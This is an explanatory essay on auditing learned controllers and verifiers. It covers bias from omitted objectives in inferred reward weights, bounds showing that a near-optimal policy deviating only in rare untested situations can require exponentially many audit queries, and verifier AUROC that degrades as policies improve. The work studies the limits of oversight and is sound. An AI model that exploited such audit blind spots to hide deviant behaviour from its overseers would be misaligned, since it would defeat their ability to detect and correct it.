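Suppose the true weights are 0.5 on comfort, 0.2 on saving energy and 0.3 on reducing compressor wear, and each unit of energy saved also saves 0.8 units of wear. The difference in weighted return between two policies is

0.5 · Δcomfort + 0.2 · Δenergy + 0.3 · (0.8 · Δenergy) = 0.5 · Δcomfort + 0.44 · Δenergy

An auditor who leaves out wear finds an energy weight of 0.44 on the same scale. The inferred exchange rate is 0.5/0.44 = 1.14 units of energy per unit of comfort, whereas the configured weights imply 2.5. The auditor would conclude that the controller puts less than half the intended value on comfort, although it follows the configured weights exactly.

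In general, the missing objective adds

(weight on wear) · (wear saved per unit of energy saved, with comfort held fixed)

to the energy weight. This can be negative. If the controller saves energy by switching the compressor on and off more often, and each unit saved costs 0.8 units of wear, the energy weight comes out as 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04. The controller would appear to waste energy on purpose.

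The rate of 1.14 still correctly describes what the controller does under present conditions, but it is a mistake to attribute it to the energy weight. If engineers install a compressor with only 0.2 units of wear per unit of energy and retrain the controller with the same weights, the rate becomes 0.5/0.26 = 1.92. An audit that ignored wear would still predict 1.14.

A missing objective that varies independently of comfort and energy distorts the estimated trade-off less. It acts like extra noise, which shrinks both coefficients by roughly the same proportion and leaves their ratio about right.

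The auditor may be able to limit the error even without measuring wear. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) shows for causal estimates in economics that a judgement about how much an omitted variable could explain is enough to bound the bias. The paper doesn't discuss reward inference, but a simple linear version of the idea works here. Suppose the engineers are confident that wear counts at most 0.6 times as much as comfort, and that a unit of energy saves between 0 and 0.8 units of wear. The estimated weight on energy is 0.88 times the weight on comfort. The part due to wear is at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the true ratio is between 0.40 and 0.88, and the exchange rate is between 1.14 and 2.5. The auditor can report this range, which no longer supports an accusation against the controller.

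### Checking the assumptions

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully but don't test any way of doing so. The auditor of a controller can make three practical checks.

The simplest check is to fit the weights on part of the log and predict the controller's choices in the rest. The auditor can also train an ordinary classifier to predict the same choices from the sensor readings, without using any objectives. If the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and the weighted sum only 80 per cent, the behaviour has a pattern that the weights don't capture. The held-out data should come from different conditions, such as another season or building. In the wear example, two weights predict every choice as long as wear follows energy, so testing on randomly chosen days wouldn't reveal a problem. Good prediction also doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right, as the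 failure-aware rewards of Patel and colleagues showed.

Next, the auditor can add candidate objectives, such as wear, noise or the number of compressor starts, and refit. A candidate matters if it improves prediction on held-out data or changes the exchange rate between the others. If adding wear moves the rate from 1.14 to 2.5, the first estimate was unreliable. But with many candidates, some will improve prediction by chance, so the auditor should confirm any apparent finding on new data.

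To separate objectives that always move together in the logs, the auditor needs situations in which they vary independently. In the table, the auditor finds the controller's switch point for saving one unit of energy in three invented situations.

| Way of saving one unit of energy | Wear saved | Most comfort the controller gives up | Implied energy per unit of comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the compressor less | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.14 |
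| Turning down an electric heater | 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Switching the compressor on and off more often | −0.4 | 0.16 | 6.25 |

If energy really had a weight of 0.44 and wear didn't count, the third column would be 0.88 in every row. The difference between the first two rows also gives the missing weight for wear. Saving 0.8 units of wear is worth 0.48 units of comfort, so each unit of wear is worth 0.6 units of comfort, which matches the ratio of 0.3 to 0.5.

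Altered situations can also show that the assumed discount factor is wrong. In the preheating example, the auditor who assumed 0.99 would infer a rate of 1.77 for comfort that arrives after one hour and 1.39 for comfort that arrives after three. A rate that falls steadily as the delay grows suggests that the controller discounts the future more heavily than assumed. Extrapolating the trend back to zero delay gives the correct rate of 2.

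### How many queries an audit can need

These checks cover only the situations the auditor tries. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) proves a limit on how much a given number of queries can reveal about the untried situations.

Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers all earn nearly the best possible return. They behave identically except that each opens the ventilation fully under one combination of sensor readings, which is different for each controller. The auditor knows all the candidates and wants to find out which one is installed. In each query, the auditor submits one situation and receives the probabilities of all the actions.

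With M equally likely candidates, suppose that in any situation at most b of them depart from the common response. After n queries, at most nb candidates could have given themselves away. The installed one is among them with probability nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it. Otherwise at least M − nb candidates remain and the auditor has to guess. The probability of success is therefore at most

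nb/M + ((M − nb)/M) · (1/(M − nb)) = (nb + 1)/M

For M = 1,000, b = 1 and n = 99, the chance is 10 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would take at least 899 queries. The title calls the number of queries exponential because describing one of M candidates takes log₂ M bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of queries.

To show that such cases exist, Shihab and colleagues build a decision problem in which a starting state leads at random to one of M branches. Every action earns the same reward, so all policies are optimal, and policy i takes an unusual action only on branch i. Their definition of success also requires the candidate policies to differ enough in how often they take each action in each state that a wrong guess would not count as correct.

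Real queries may return one sampled action instead of the action probabilities. For this case, Shihab and colleagues consider the easier task of deciding whether any of M candidate situations is unusual. The number of samples needed grows with M divided by the information in each sample. With 64 candidates and an action whose probability rises from 50 to 52 per cent in only one of them, it is on the order of 160,000 samples. If the probability rises to 58 per cent, it is on the order of 10,000.

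An audit can be easy even when there are many candidates. On an 8 × 8 grid, 3,432 shortest routes connect opposite corners. The auditor can ask for the action in the first square, follow it to the next square, and repeat, learning the whole route in 14 queries. Half of the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates half of the candidates. In the formula, b is therefore at least 1,716, and the bound no longer restricts anything.

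A switch point is easy to find for the same reason. If the controller has one exchange rate, each probe rules out a large part of the remaining range. The bound applies to identifying the installed policy, not the weights that explain it. In the branching example, every policy is optimal for any weights, so identifying the policy wouldn't narrow the weights at all. An audit of trade-offs can mislead if the controller has the estimated rate in the tested situations and a different one in a situation that nobody tested. The average return limits only the average harm. A deviation that loses 50 units of comfort, in a situation that arises one day in 1,000, adds just 0.05 units a day to the regret.

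Shihab and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first assumes the auditor already has a list of representative policies that covers everything the training process could produce, and a set of situations that distinguishes them. Querying the learned policy in those situations then identifies the right representative. But in the branching example the set still needs about M situations, and compiling the list may be harder than the audit.

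The second remedy changes the training. The engineers subtract from the return a penalty equal to λ times the distance between the policy's behaviour and that of a trusted reference policy. If the reference is optimal and the trained policy comes within α of the best penalised return, the distance between them is at most α/λ. On a 6 × 6 grid with α = 0.01, a penalty of λ = 0.02 reduces the number of possible routes from 252 to 16, and λ = 0.1 leaves only the reference route. This makes the audit easier, but an operator who already has a trusted, optimal policy could install that one instead. In practice, the reference would more likely be trusted but somewhat inefficient, a case that the theorem doesn't cover.

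### Policies that stop producing failures

Improving a policy can also make its records less informative. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study this for *verifiers*, programs that score a model's outputs. In their task, an output succeeds only if it meets two requirements. One component of the verifier checks the first requirement. The auditor uses AUROC to measure how well this component ranks successes above failures among new outputs.

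Some failures violate the first requirement, which the component should detect. Others meet it and violate only the second, and a component that checks only the first requirement has no basis for ranking these below the successes. If q is the share of failures of this latter kind, a perfect component has an AUROC of

(1 − q) · 1 + q · ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learns the first requirement, q approaches 1 and the AUROC approaches 0.5, or chance. In an engine-design task, training raised the share of feasible designs from 26 to 87 per cent, and the AUROC of an exact feasibility check fell from 0.833 to 0.515. In a task where mathematics answers had to be in a certain format, the AUROC of the format check fell from 0.922 to 0.519, although neither check was faulty.

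The test can even give a worse component a higher score. On the engine designs, a trained feasibility checker that had also learned something about the second requirement scored 0.532, compared with 0.515 for the exact check, although the trained checker ranked infeasible designs less reliably.

Retraining the component in response to the low score can then damage it. On a task of designing heart-signal classifiers for small devices, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the component on the improved policy's outputs, with overall success as the label. Its ability to recognise violations of the first requirement, measured on the original policy's outputs, fell from an AUROC of 1.00 to about 0.9 for small neural networks and between 0.5 and 0.6 for boosted decision trees. Using correct labels for the first requirement helped but wasn't always enough, because the new outputs contained so few violations.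 Adding outputs from the original policy, with those labels, kept the AUROC at 1.00. The remedy is to test the component on violations of its own requirement and to keep such violations in its training data. The evidence for this damage comes mainly from this one task, where the requirement is a fixed limit on time and memory, and the researchers did not retrain a verifier based on a large language model.

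This result doesn't carry over directly to weights. The AUROC of a perfect component changes with the mix of failures, but an estimate of the exchange rate from individual choices doesn't if the behavioural model and the list of objectives are right, because the model already accounts for the stakes in each situation. The estimate only becomes less precise. Under the noisy-choice model, a choice that the controller makes 99 per cent of the time carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as an evenly balanced one with equally large differences between the actions.

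If the list is incomplete, the mix affects the estimate. In the wear example, an auditor who pools days when the compressor runs with days when only the electric heater runs will get a rate between 1.14 and 2.5. As the controller learns to rely less on the compressor, the estimate will drift towards 2.5, even though the controller's weights haven't changed.

The auditor can't add an earlier controller's choices to the data, because they reflect that controller's trade-off, but can still use the situations it encountered. With query access, the auditor can submit the cold, crowded mornings from the earlier controller's logs to the current controller and record the current one's choices.
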